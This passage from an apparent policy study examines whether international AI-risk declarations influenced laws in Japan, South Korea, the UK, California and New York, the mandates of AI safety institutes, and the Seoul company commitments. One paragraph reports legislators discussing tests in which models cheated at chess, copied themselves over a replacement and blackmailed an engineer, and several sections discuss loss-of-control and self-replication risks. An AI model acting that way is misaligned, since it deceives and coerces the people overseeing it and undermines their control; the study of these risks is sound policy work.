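Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom each hosted the talks that produced one of the main texts on AI risk. Their officials worked on the drafts, so if such texts change national law, the effect should be easiest to find in these three countries. None of the three has written the specific dangers named in its text into binding duties for developers. California has done so for several of those dangers, though an American state cannot sign an international declaration. Its legislators also left an unusually full record of where their wording came from.

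### Japan and the Hiroshima process

In February 2024, members of Japan's ruling party outlined a law that would have required developers of advanced models to notify the government and report to it. According to *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, the party was following regulatory trends in the EU and the United States. It wanted to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world, and not necessarily to reduce danger inside Japan. This is close to what Simmons and her co-authors call emulation, because the drafters cared about Japan's standing among its peers.

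Japan's parliament passed a much milder law, the AI Promotion Act, on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* explains that the act creates a headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy, with no penalty for those that don't. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then advise the companies involved. The act lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as examples of harm, but not the weapons and self-replicating models named in the Hiroshima Code.

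The Hiroshima Process's influence is easier to see in the act's instruction to the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. CSIS suggests that officials could use the G7's reporting framework when they investigate advanced models, though the act does not require this. The G7 published its code 19 months before the act passed, so the timing is consistent with influence, but no distinctive phrase links the two texts.

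Japan also influenced international texts. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, recounts that Japan proposed eight principles for AI research when it chaired the G7 in 2016, and that the OECD's 2019 principles reflected them. Japan's 2024 business guidelines then referred to guidance from the OECD, the G7 and the UN, among many others. A citation in those guidelines may therefore credit an international body with an idea that came from Japanese officials. In its 2017 research guidelines, Japan asked developers to pay attention to controllability, one of the eight principles. Yoshinaga now suggests reviving it because AI systems are becoming more autonomous. Japan signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns about "issues of control", but that evidently did not revive the principle.

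The Japanese public showed little demand for a stronger law. CSIS finds that it is more optimistic about AI than Western publics, and that there is almost no discussion in Japan of imposing strict rules before harm occurs. If that is right, Japanese campaigners could have quoted a more frightening text from Hiroshima, but few people would have listened.

### South Korea and the Seoul summit

South Korean politicians were working towards a general AI law before the Seoul summit. A parliamentary subcommittee approved an early version in February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley summit. That bill lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024, a week after South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May. Members of the new Assembly introduced fresh bills, a committee merged 19 of them, and the Assembly passed the resulting AI Basic Act on 26 December. The summit is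 therefore more likely to have affected the law's contents than its existence.

If nonbinding texts influenced South Korea's AI Basic Act, they most likely influenced its article on safety. Since 22 January 2026, companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold have had to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to monitor and respond to accidents. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The article doesn't mention either of the dangers that ministers had singled out in Seoul, which were that AI could help people with weapons and that it could escape human oversight.

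The law in Korea, the summit's host, thus imposes a duty but doesn't use the summit's specific wording. The EU AI Act explains that duty at least as well as the summit does, because the Act also uses a computing threshold and became law a few months earlier. Without a committee report or ministry memorandum that credits the summit, the argument that it influenced Korean law depends on timing.

### The United Kingdom after Bletchley

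The United Kingdom is the strongest evidence against the view that strong wording produces law. Its government hosted the Bletchley summit and signed a declaration that included the word "catastrophic", but three years later Parliament has still not passed a law on frontier AI.

A week before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in a speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, and the declaration did not change that policy. In its manifesto of June 2024, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and it won the election the next month. Bletchley may have contributed to that promise. But the declaration contains no call for governments to legislate, so critics cannot use it to show that ministers have broken a commitment.

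British policy also influenced the declaration. The government had called its white paper of March 2023 *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, and seven months later the Bletchley signatories agreed to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. The phrase almost certainly came from the British government, which had used it to argue against a general AI law, and it later appeared in California.

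Britain did more than any other country to get the most alarming adjective in any of the texts adopted, but the word was not enough to produce binding rules there. Britain did build an institute to test advanced models.

### California's vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener published an outline of a frontier AI bill in September 2023, about seven weeks before the Bletchley summit, and introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The bill's stated aim was already to prevent "critical harms" when the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered it on 2 April, seven weeks before the Seoul summit.

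Wiener's bill defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused or materially enabled by a covered model, according to a legal summary reposted by Publicnow (2024). The routes to such harm included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Company safety frameworks had figures like these, but no international text did. In September 2023 Anthropic's policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of catastrophe, and OpenAI published a similar formula that December. Wiener's numbers were far lower, but his pairing of casualties with dollars is closer to the companies' documents than to anything agreed at Bletchley.

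In August 2024, Wiener said that SB 1047 "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. He could have meant the Seoul Commitments of that May, the White House promises of 2023 or both. The Seoul Commitments can't explain why he began the bill, which predates them. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered it four weeks after Seoul, its analysts opened with a warning from current and former AI company employees about possible human extinction, rather than with the companies' commitments.

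Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes, he agreed that the state could not wait for a "major catastrophe" before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting, and lacked an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. Stronger warnings would probably not have changed his mind, since he already accepted the danger and wanted better evidence and a different scope.

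### From an international scientific report to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of academics for that evidence. In response, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They "build directly upon" Bengio's International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts, to describe the risks. Thirty countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN nominated members of the International Report's advisory panel.

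The wording can be traced from there into the law. Bommasani and colleagues adopted the international report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They also summarised its list of dangers for which evidence was unclear but growing: large effects on the labour market, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". SB 53, the bill Wiener wrote after the veto, opens with legislative findings. One finding, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, warns of catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The finding omits the labour market but lists the other dangers in the same order.

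In a letter reproduced by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), the sponsors of SB 53 quoted the state report's phrase about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control and described these as the risks the bill aims to address. The letter dates from before the vote and concerns a specific choice, so it is good evidence of influence. The same influence may also explain part of the operative text. SB 1047 covered crimes that a model commits with little human oversight but had no separate entry for a model that escapes control. SB 53 includes an entry for a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

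However, legislators had other reasons to worry about control. The Assembly privacy committee discussed tests in which models tried to cheat at chess, copy themselves over a replacement and blackmail an engineer. The documents show at most that an international scientific report supplied some of the vocabulary and authority.

That report exists because governments at Bletchley backed a scientific assessment, so the influence of that decision is easier to trace in California than the influence of the adjective they chose. When Bommasani and colleagues discuss which companies a law should cover, they quote the British sentence in the Bletchley Declaration about a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to argue that obligations should match the risk and should not overburden small firms. Supporters of a lighter law could therefore quote the declaration as easily as supporters of a stricter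 one.

They mention other international texts only briefly, citing the G7 code and the Seoul Commitments as existing sources of transparency and security practices, and an OECD tool that collects news of AI incidents as one model for a reporting system. The argument relies little on these references and more on American experience with tobacco, energy and the internet.

### What the California record leaves out

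California's final law cites no text from the OECD, the G7, the UN or the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Its findings credit the state's expert group. The Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis cites no such text either. Nor does the Assembly privacy committee's 29-page analysis, though it relies repeatedly on the International AI Safety Report. The Assembly analysts name three sources for the bill: SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the state's expert report. The absence is informative because the analysts footnoted many other sources, including news stories and a statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of AI experts.

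A law can borrow wording from a nonbinding text without citing it. SB 53 defines an AI model as a machine-based system that can, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". This is the OECD's wording of November 2023, with small changes. Legislators could have taken it from existing California law rather than from an OECD document, because the state had put nearly the same definition into several statutes in 2024.

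The Seoul Commitments may have had an indirect effect. One finding in SB 53 states that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice". Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote to legislators that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other companies already followed. If some companies published frameworks only because they had promised to in Seoul, then the summit made the California law easier to pass. The legislative record doesn't establish how far the promise changed what companies did.

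### Stronger words, weaker duties

The law firm Goodwin's briefing *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) says Newsom signed the new law on 29 September 2025 and describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of it. The two California bills and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) use similar definitions with different numbers.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
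|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| People | Mass casualties | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
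| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation |

The computing threshold first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, then in SB 1047 and later in SB 53. In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener explained SB 53's threshold as consistent with his earlier bill. The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, so California followed American precedent on this detail.

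California's AI safety bills adopted stronger wording while their requirements were weakened. SB 1047 referred to "critical" harm and would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Early versions of SB 53 also used "critical risk", which amendments changed to "catastrophic risk". The signed law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents, but lets them decide what level of risk is acceptable. Amendments in September 2025 removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained to the California Senate Rules Committee that changing the adjective had not made the definition any less vague.

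This is one state's experience, and a bill that only requires disclosure might have passed under either name. Still, it shows that a legislature can write "catastrophic" into binding law while imposing modest obligations. Specifics in the definition, such as the number of deaths and the named weapons, determine what a developer must assess, and the adjective is only a label.

Comparing signatories with non-signatories provides little evidence that the international texts influenced legislation. California passed a law without signing the Bletchley or Seoul texts, while the US federal government signed both and has not passed a comparable law. California is home to many of the leading AI companies, so it had its own reasons to act.

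SB 53 may allow international technical standards to affect California's rules in future, but it gives declarations no similar role. Developers must explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. From 2027, the state's technology department must also consider thresholds used in international standards when it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

### New York and Illinois

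New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law in California. The California Assembly's privacy committee compared the two and found that they defined risks and incidents similarly. They differed mainly in their deadlines and penalties, and in SB 53's requirement for a transparency report on each released model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it, and presented the result as building on California's framework. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

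Given that public credit to California and the shared definitions, borrowing between the states is the best-supported explanation. This is policy diffusion, but within one country and between legislatures that faced the same companies and campaigners. Any influence from Bletchley or Seoul would have had to come through the same American bills, which show only slight signs of it.

Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that Illinois legislators were considering safety protocols and annual third-party audits, and the state's SB 315 dates from 2026. By then, Illinois drafters could copy from the California and New York laws. A resemblance between SB 315 and an international declaration would therefore be almost no evidence of influence unless the drafters had cited the declaration or used wording from it that is missing from both state laws.

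### UN resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

None of these laws can be traced to the General Assembly's 2024 AI resolutions or to the Global Digital Compact. Only general references to the UN turn up. Bommasani and colleagues include it in a list of bodies working on AI policy, and Japan's business guidelines refer to UN guidance among a dozen other sources.

Timing explains some of this, since SB 1047 was already before the California legislature when the UN General Assembly adopted its first AI resolution in March 2024, and Korea's earlier bill was more than a year old. The resolutions' content explains more, because they ask states to encourage safe AI and help poorer countries gain access to it, which most governments could claim to be doing already. An official can cite the resolutions in support of nearly any AI strategy, so even a citation would be weak evidence that they had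 changed that strategy.

The member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The text contains little about catastrophe, but some of its instructions are firm, such as not to use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. UNESCO follows it up with readiness assessments, in which national experts and officials answer a long questionnaire about the country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. The resulting report recommends next steps for the government. This process brings the Recommendation to the attention of the people who write policy, which a General Assembly resolution can't do by itself.

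Chile was among the first countries to complete a UNESCO assessment. In May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress, and UNESCO announced that both followed its recommendations. The timing is consistent with this claim, but the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, as the EU AI Act does, so its main structure has another likely source. UNESCO also designs the assessments, helps carry them out and publishes the results, which gives it an interest in finding that they worked. A Chilean legislative record linking a particular clause to the assessment would be much stronger evidence than UNESCO's announcement.

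### How far UN texts command support

The Global Digital Compact led to a UN scientific panel on AI, and governments' votes on its membership show how the consensus of 2024 has changed. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, the Associated Press reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the three-year terms. The panel assesses the effects and risks of AI but cannot regulate anything.

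The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". Under the previous president, the United States had led the drafting of the Assembly's first AI resolution. Ukraine abstained because its diplomats objected to a Russian member of the panel, not because of AI risk. Another 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote, so the result shows broad support and very little open opposition, but falls well short of unanimity.

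A vote in November 2026 was much closer. *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией*, a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, gives the result as 79 in favour, 57 against and 42 abstentions. The vote took place in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, although the headline credits the Assembly itself. In its draft, Russia warned against a few companies and states monopolising AI, called for wider access for developing countries and left out military uses. Russia's deputy ambassador blamed Western states for the opposition.

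Only 44 per cent of participating countries supported the Russian text. The draft was about access and market power, and many delegations may have been voting on Russia itself, so the result isn't evidence that governments have turned against warnings about AI. The two results suggest that support in the UN depends heavily on who proposes a text and what it would set up. A sponsor who wanted the Assembly to adopt the word "catastrophic" would face the same politics, and the United States already opposes a UN role in governing AI.

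### The cases compared

| Case | Sequence | Citation found | Rival explanation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Hiroshima Code 2023; act 2025 | General duty to follow international norms | Japan's own long-standing policy, which also shaped the G7 and OECD texts | Moderate for alignment; very weak for risk wording |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | First bill 2023; Seoul summit May 2024; act December 2024 | None identified | Earlier Korean bills and the EU AI Act | Weak |
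| United Kingdom | Bletchley 2023; no frontier AI law by late 2026 | Not applicable | Governments preferred to avoid or delay legislation | Counts against the claim that strong wording is enough |
| California, SB 53 | Bill outline September 2023; Bletchley; veto 2024; expert report and law 2025 | None in the law or committee analyses; several in the expert report | Company frameworks, SB 1047 and local politics | Strong for wording from the International AI Safety Report; weak for any declaration |
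| New York, RAISE Act | Passed June 2025; amended after SB 53 | Governor credited California | Borrowing between states | Strong for California's influence; weak for international texts |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 2026, after both other states | None identified | Copying from California or New York | Too thin to support a claim |
| General Assembly resolutions and Global Digital Compact | 2024, after several of the bills had begun | General references only | Governments already had similar policies | No national measure traced |
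| UNESCO Recommendation | Adopted 2021; assessment in Chile, then policy and bill in 2024 | UNESCO's own announcement | The EU AI Act as a model | Moderate for reaching ministries; weak for changing law |

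## The mandates of AI safety institutes

Between November 2023 and early 2025, eight governments and the EU each set up a public body to test advanced AI models and study their dangers. These AI safety institutes are a more substantial result than a citation or a copied phrase, because they require money and staff. A nonbinding text might plausibly lead to one, since a minister can open a small institute without new legislation.

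The international texts may have spread the idea that a responsible government has an AI safety institute, or they may have determined which risks the institutes study. A government could copy the idea of an institute from another country without reading what the texts say about risk, so their wording on risk matters most for the choice of risks to study.

### The order of events in autumn 2023

Britain's institute began as a taskforce that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced in April 2023, about six months before the Bletchley summit. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, lists three names for it within a year but describes its purpose throughout as evaluating and reducing AI risks. The team was already working on the risks that models might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons when the UK Government published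 its progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), dated 7 September. It had also hired or partnered with outside specialists. One of them, ARC Evals, tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt, an ability it called "autonomous replication and adaptation".

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, announced the institute on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit. He said that countries lacked a shared understanding of the risks and that Britain would "push hard to agree the first ever international statement" about them, so the declaration had not yet been agreed when he promised the institute. His technology secretary, Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, gave a House of Lords committee the same date for the announcement. The AI Security Institute, as the body is now called, describes itself as "launched at" the summit, but the government had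 decided to create it before the launch ceremony there on 2 November.

British officials had seen drafts of the declaration because their government was negotiating it, which makes the declaration more a product of the same office than a cause of the institute. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, was also vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. According to a later progress report from the UK Government, the taskforce's researchers opened the summit with demonstrations, and the government published its own paper on AI risk just beforehand.

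The founding document, the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), refers readers to that British paper for the risks, and not to the declaration. It lists four priorities for testing:

- uses of AI that could help criminals or attackers, including in cybercrime, biology, chemistry and disinformation;
- harm to society, such as bias, manipulation and loss of privacy;
- the weakness of the safeguards built into AI systems;
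- loss of control, including the ability to deceive operators, "autonomously replicate, or adapt to human attempts to intervene".

The last item's wording is much closer to ARC Evals' phrase from September than to the declaration's "unintended issues of control", which does not appear in the document. The institute's money also came from the taskforce. Ministers promised to continue its 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money.

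The summit did give the institute some new tasks. Ministers wrote that it would share test results with other countries "as agreed at the AI Safety Summit". They also made it the secretariat for what became the International AI Safety Report. Sunak had proposed that report in his speech, but he needed other countries to nominate experts for it. An international agreement therefore changed the British institute's work, through an instruction to produce something rather than a description of danger.

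In the United States, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, 270 days to write guidelines for testing models. It also directed NIST to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Two days later the administration announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute would support the department's duties under the order. A year later the department still counted the institute among its achievements in carrying out the order.

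The US institute may well have been announced when it was because of the summit. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), released on the day the summit opened, presents the institute as one of several measures announced for Kamala Harris's trip to London. It also names Britain's "planned" institute, which Sunak had announced six days earlier, as a future partner. The Americans may have copied the name from him, or wanted a matching body to announce on British soil. Either explanation could be true even if the text that governments signed that week persuaded no one.

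The first American mandate also listed noticeably different risks from the British one, although the two governments had signed the same declaration in the same week. It built on NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk and called for guidance on watermarks, discrimination, transparency and privacy, as well as tests for "dangerous capabilities". It didn't mention loss of control.

### The later institutes

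The Seoul summit of May 2024 is a more plausible cause, because its leaders adopted a statement about institutes. In the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU "commend" work to "create or expand" public bodies for AI safety and state their ambition to form an international network. But several institutes were already open or had funding by then.

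| Body | Date | Basis | Risks or tasks named at the start | Link to an international text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Announced 26 October 2023; launched 2 November | Government paper; taskforce of April 2023 | Misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards, loss of control | Bletchley agreements on sharing results and on a scientific report |
| United States | Announced 1 November 2023 | Executive Order 14110 and NIST's risk framework | Dangerous capabilities, discrimination, AI-made content, privacy | None given as its basis |
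| EU AI Office | Commission decision, 24 January 2024 | AI Act | Systemic risks of general-purpose models | The G7's list of dangers, through the AI Act |
| Japan | Announced December 2023; launched 14 February 2024 | Government announcement | Evaluation methods and standards | Hiroshima Process and Bletchley summit, in the institute's later account |
| Canada | Funded in April 2024; opened November 2024 | Federal budget | Safe development and use of advanced AI | Already a partner of the US institute when the Seoul summit opened |
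| Singapore | Named May 2024 | Existing university research centre | Testing and safe model design | Partner of the British institute from November 2023 |
| South Korea | Promised May 2024; opened 27 November 2024 | President's pledge at the Seoul summit | Misuse, technical limits, loss of control | Seoul statement |
| India | Announced 30 January 2025 | National AI programme | Tools for safe and trusted AI | Seoul ministerial statement, but not the statement on institutes |
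| France | Announced 31 January 2025 | Government decision | Systemic risks to national security; reliability of models | Seoul statement |

Japan's case is the best documented of the later ones. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) gives the reason as "growing international interests about the AI safety". More than a year later, a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) said that the government had established it "following" the Hiroshima Process and the British summit, which could mean because of them or simply after them. By the time Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the institute, Japan had led the negotiations on a G7 code, attended Bletchley, and seen Britain and the United States each announce an institute. Any of these could have prompted him. The British and American announcements are a plausible influence, because a country whose allies have bodies that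 test models needs a counterpart to work with them, and the tasks that DataGuidance's *Japan* summarises are about evaluation methods, standards and work with foreign counterparts.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Fact Sheet of AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) lists the OECD Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation among international agreements. A citation like this is the lowest level of influence, and the institute had been open for a year at the time.

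Canada's government budgeted C$50 million for an institute in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. On the day the summit opened, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* already named the institutes of Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore, and the European AI Office, as partners. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes the Seoul statement as building on measures its signatories had taken since Bletchley. In the Seoul Declaration, as published by the UK Government, leaders support "existing and ongoing efforts" to create institutes. Downs and his co-authors would call this a shallow promise, since the governments were endorsing what many of them were already doing.

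South Korea is the strongest case for the Seoul summit having led a country to create an institute. President Yoon Suk Yeol himself linked the two, saying at the summit that his government would work towards an institute and join the planned network. The institute opened six months later. However, hosts help write summit statements, so South Korean officials who already wanted an institute may have added the praise for institutes to strengthen their case at home. Budget papers from before May 2024 could settle this if they show whether the ministry had already asked for the money.

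Comparing adopters with non-adopters suggests that the statement had little effect. Germany and Italy adopted it but were not among the founding members of the institutes' network. India did not adopt it but announced an institute eight months later, although the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists India among the ministers who agreed a separate text the day after the statement. China adopted neither Seoul text, yet Chinese universities and research bodies presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in Paris in February 2025. Part of the resemblance is in the name, since the association is a coalition of existing organisations and Britain's institute is a state laboratory.

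The institutes' founding dates track the summits more closely than the signatures. Britain announced its institute a week before the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own on the opening day. Singapore named its institute in the week of the Seoul summit, when Korea also promised one. India and France announced theirs less than two weeks before the Paris summit, which India co-chaired. Ministers travelling to a summit want something to announce, and a small institute is cheap and sounds responsible. The summits did prompt these announcements, but they would have done so even if their final statements had been bland.

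Imitation of the British institute explains much of the rest. In May 2024 the UK Government described the bodies in the planned network as "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute", a description that served its own interests but is hard to dispute. Simmons and her co-authors would call this emulation, which predicts that bodies with quite different powers and resources will take similar names, as they did. Singapore gave the name to a research centre it had opened in 2022. The EU AI Office enforces a law, while Britain's institute "is not a regulator" and takes no part in decisions to release a model.

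### The network and its change of name

The Seoul statement's clearest success is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which officials launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after the summit. Its mission statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes the network as "building on" the Seoul statement. The ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not adopted the statement on institutes, though its minister had agreed to the longer text in Seoul.

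Even here, the text was only part of the cause. American officials had already arranged partnerships with several of the institutes, and Raimondo announced the San Francisco meeting as the Seoul summit began, so she must have planned it before leaders adopted the statement. Still, the statement brought in governments without such partnerships and gave them a shared text to cite.

The Seoul statement names no specific danger, such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It mentions risks only in general terms, as a subject on which institutes might share information. Its adopters still formed a network of institutes, much as UN members created a scientific panel based on the mildly worded Global Digital Compact.

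In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces Britain's new role as coordinator. The network had the same ten members as at its launch, according to UK Tech News' *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025), so India, which had its own institute by then, was still not a member.

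The network kept working under the new name. Its members continued to develop common practice for evaluating models at a later meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The governments had stopped using the vocabulary of the Seoul statement, which has "AI Safety Science" in its title, but they had not withdrawn or amended it.

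### How the mandates changed in 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. Among other things, the revocation removed a requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, including any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or was capable of "self-replication or propagation". The United States was still a signatory of the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but neither contained anything that could keep that requirement in force.

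On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a criminal misuse team at the institute, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security.

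| Subject | UK, November 2023 | UK, February 2025 | US, November 2023 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "biological or chemical science" and "weapons acquisition" | "chemical and biological weapons" | "dangerous capabilities", with no weapon named | "biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Cyberattacks | "cyber-criminality" | "cyber-attacks" | Not named separately | "cybersecurity" |
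| Bias | "biased outputs and reasoning" | "will not focus on bias" | "harmful algorithmic discrimination" | Not mentioned |
| False or AI-made content | "large-scale disinformation campaigns" | Only sexual images of children | "watermarking AI-generated content" | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | One of four priorities | Not in the announcement; the minister's letter refers to risks "from the models themselves" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
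| Foreign systems | Not singled out | Models "wherever they come from" | Not singled out | "adversary AI systems" |

The Bletchley Declaration, which both governments had signed, covers bias, weapons and cyberattacks. Both governments dropped bias but kept the other two. They kept the parts that their security agencies cared about and discarded the others, so national security explains the pattern better than adherence to the declaration does.

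The new American mandate also moved away from the cooperation the summits had promoted. In 2023 the institute was to share information with its foreign peers, but the U.S. Department of Commerce now asked CAISI to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It also limited CAISI's evaluations to "demonstrable risks". On a strict reading, that phrase excludes the danger ministers had described in Seoul, that models might escape human oversight, because nobody has yet demonstrated it.

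The change at the British institute was smaller than its new name suggests. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said that it had focused on security from the start. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but ten days later he warned a parliamentary committee by letter about models that could be dangerous even without a malicious user. Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report as his authority for the warning and did not mention the Bletchley Declaration. The institute later funded research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

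This is the second place, after California, where the scientific report visibly supports a specific concern in a policy document. The evidence is weaker here because the institute had listed loss of control as a priority before the report existed. At most, the report helped a minister defend that subject while he cut others.

American policy moved further towards cybersecurity in 2026. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers choose to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The government uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models the order covers. The Congressional Research Service lists the National Security Agency, not NIST, as the lead for designing those tests, and sees the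 order as continuing a shift from AI safety to AI security. That shift began with a change of president, and none of the international texts changed in the meantime.

The EU AI Office is the only body on the list that covers risks taken partly from an international text. The AI Act tasks it with supervising models with systemic risk, and the Act's recital on those models contains the wording borrowed from the G7 and Bletchley. Only legislators can amend the Act, so a new commissioner could not remove that wording with a press release, as Kyle and Lutnick did with bias. The international wording lasted longest where a legislature had copied it into law.

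## Company commitments and reports

Companies decide what to build and release, so if a nonbinding text changes conduct, the highest of the four levels of effect, the evidence should appear in what developers test, publish and hold back. This is unusually easy to check for the Seoul summit of May 2024, where companies promised to publish a document by a fixed date.

### The Seoul Commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and the list of signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology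 Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records new signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. The framework should set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. It should also explain how the company chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. The company should check how close its models are to the thresholds and decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below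 the thresholds.

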